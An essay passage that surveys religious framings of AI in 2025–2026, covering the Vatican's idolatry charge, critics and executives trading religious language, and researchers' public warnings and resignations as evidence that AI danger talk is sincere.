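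In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It says that some people are turning to AI for meaning, and calls it idolatry to put something humans have made in the place of God. It adds that AI might tempt people more than the old idols did, because it can speak, or seems to, and that people who worshipped it would really be worshipping themselves and would become slaves to their own work. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now raised similar questions about human dignity, justice and labour.

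The Vatican's charge of idolatry, unlike Horgan's charge of religion, does not depend on whether the forecast is right. Horgan used the comparison to suggest that the Singularity would not happen. For the Vatican, even a superintelligence that worked exactly as promised would be a made thing, so worshipping it would be just as wrong. The evangelical writer Russell Moore took the forecast more seriously. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) asked why nobody seemed to care that the heads of the leading AI companies agreed their systems were almost beyond human control.

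Officials and executives also used religious language against each other. In early 2026 Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex". Amodei had refused to let the military use his company's technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In October Altman warned that giving AI "religious force" or surrendering human judgement to it was a safety problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Repudiates Ascribing 'Religious Force' to AI* (2026). Dennett had given a similar warning in 2017. Altman's warning was about how people treat AI and did not contradict his own belief in the singularity.

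### The researcher who resigned

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. Colleagues supported him publicly. His resignation is evidence against the claim that talk of danger is only marketing, because someone trying to raise Anthropic's value would hardly have given up a share of it to give such a warning.

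Coxon was not alone in speaking out. In July more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the development of advanced AI, in case automated research began to advance faster than institutions could oversee it. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao explained that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the researchers asked only for preparations. Still, the appeal is unlikely to have been advertising, because it called for powers to restrain the researchers' own employers.

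This is good evidence that many people inside the companies mean what they say. It is weaker evidence about the executives, who may share the fear and still enjoy the publicity. It does not count against the religious comparison, because people also give up money and careers for their faith. Coxon's resignation makes it harder to call him a salesman, but a critic still has to examine what the machines can do before deciding whether he is right.
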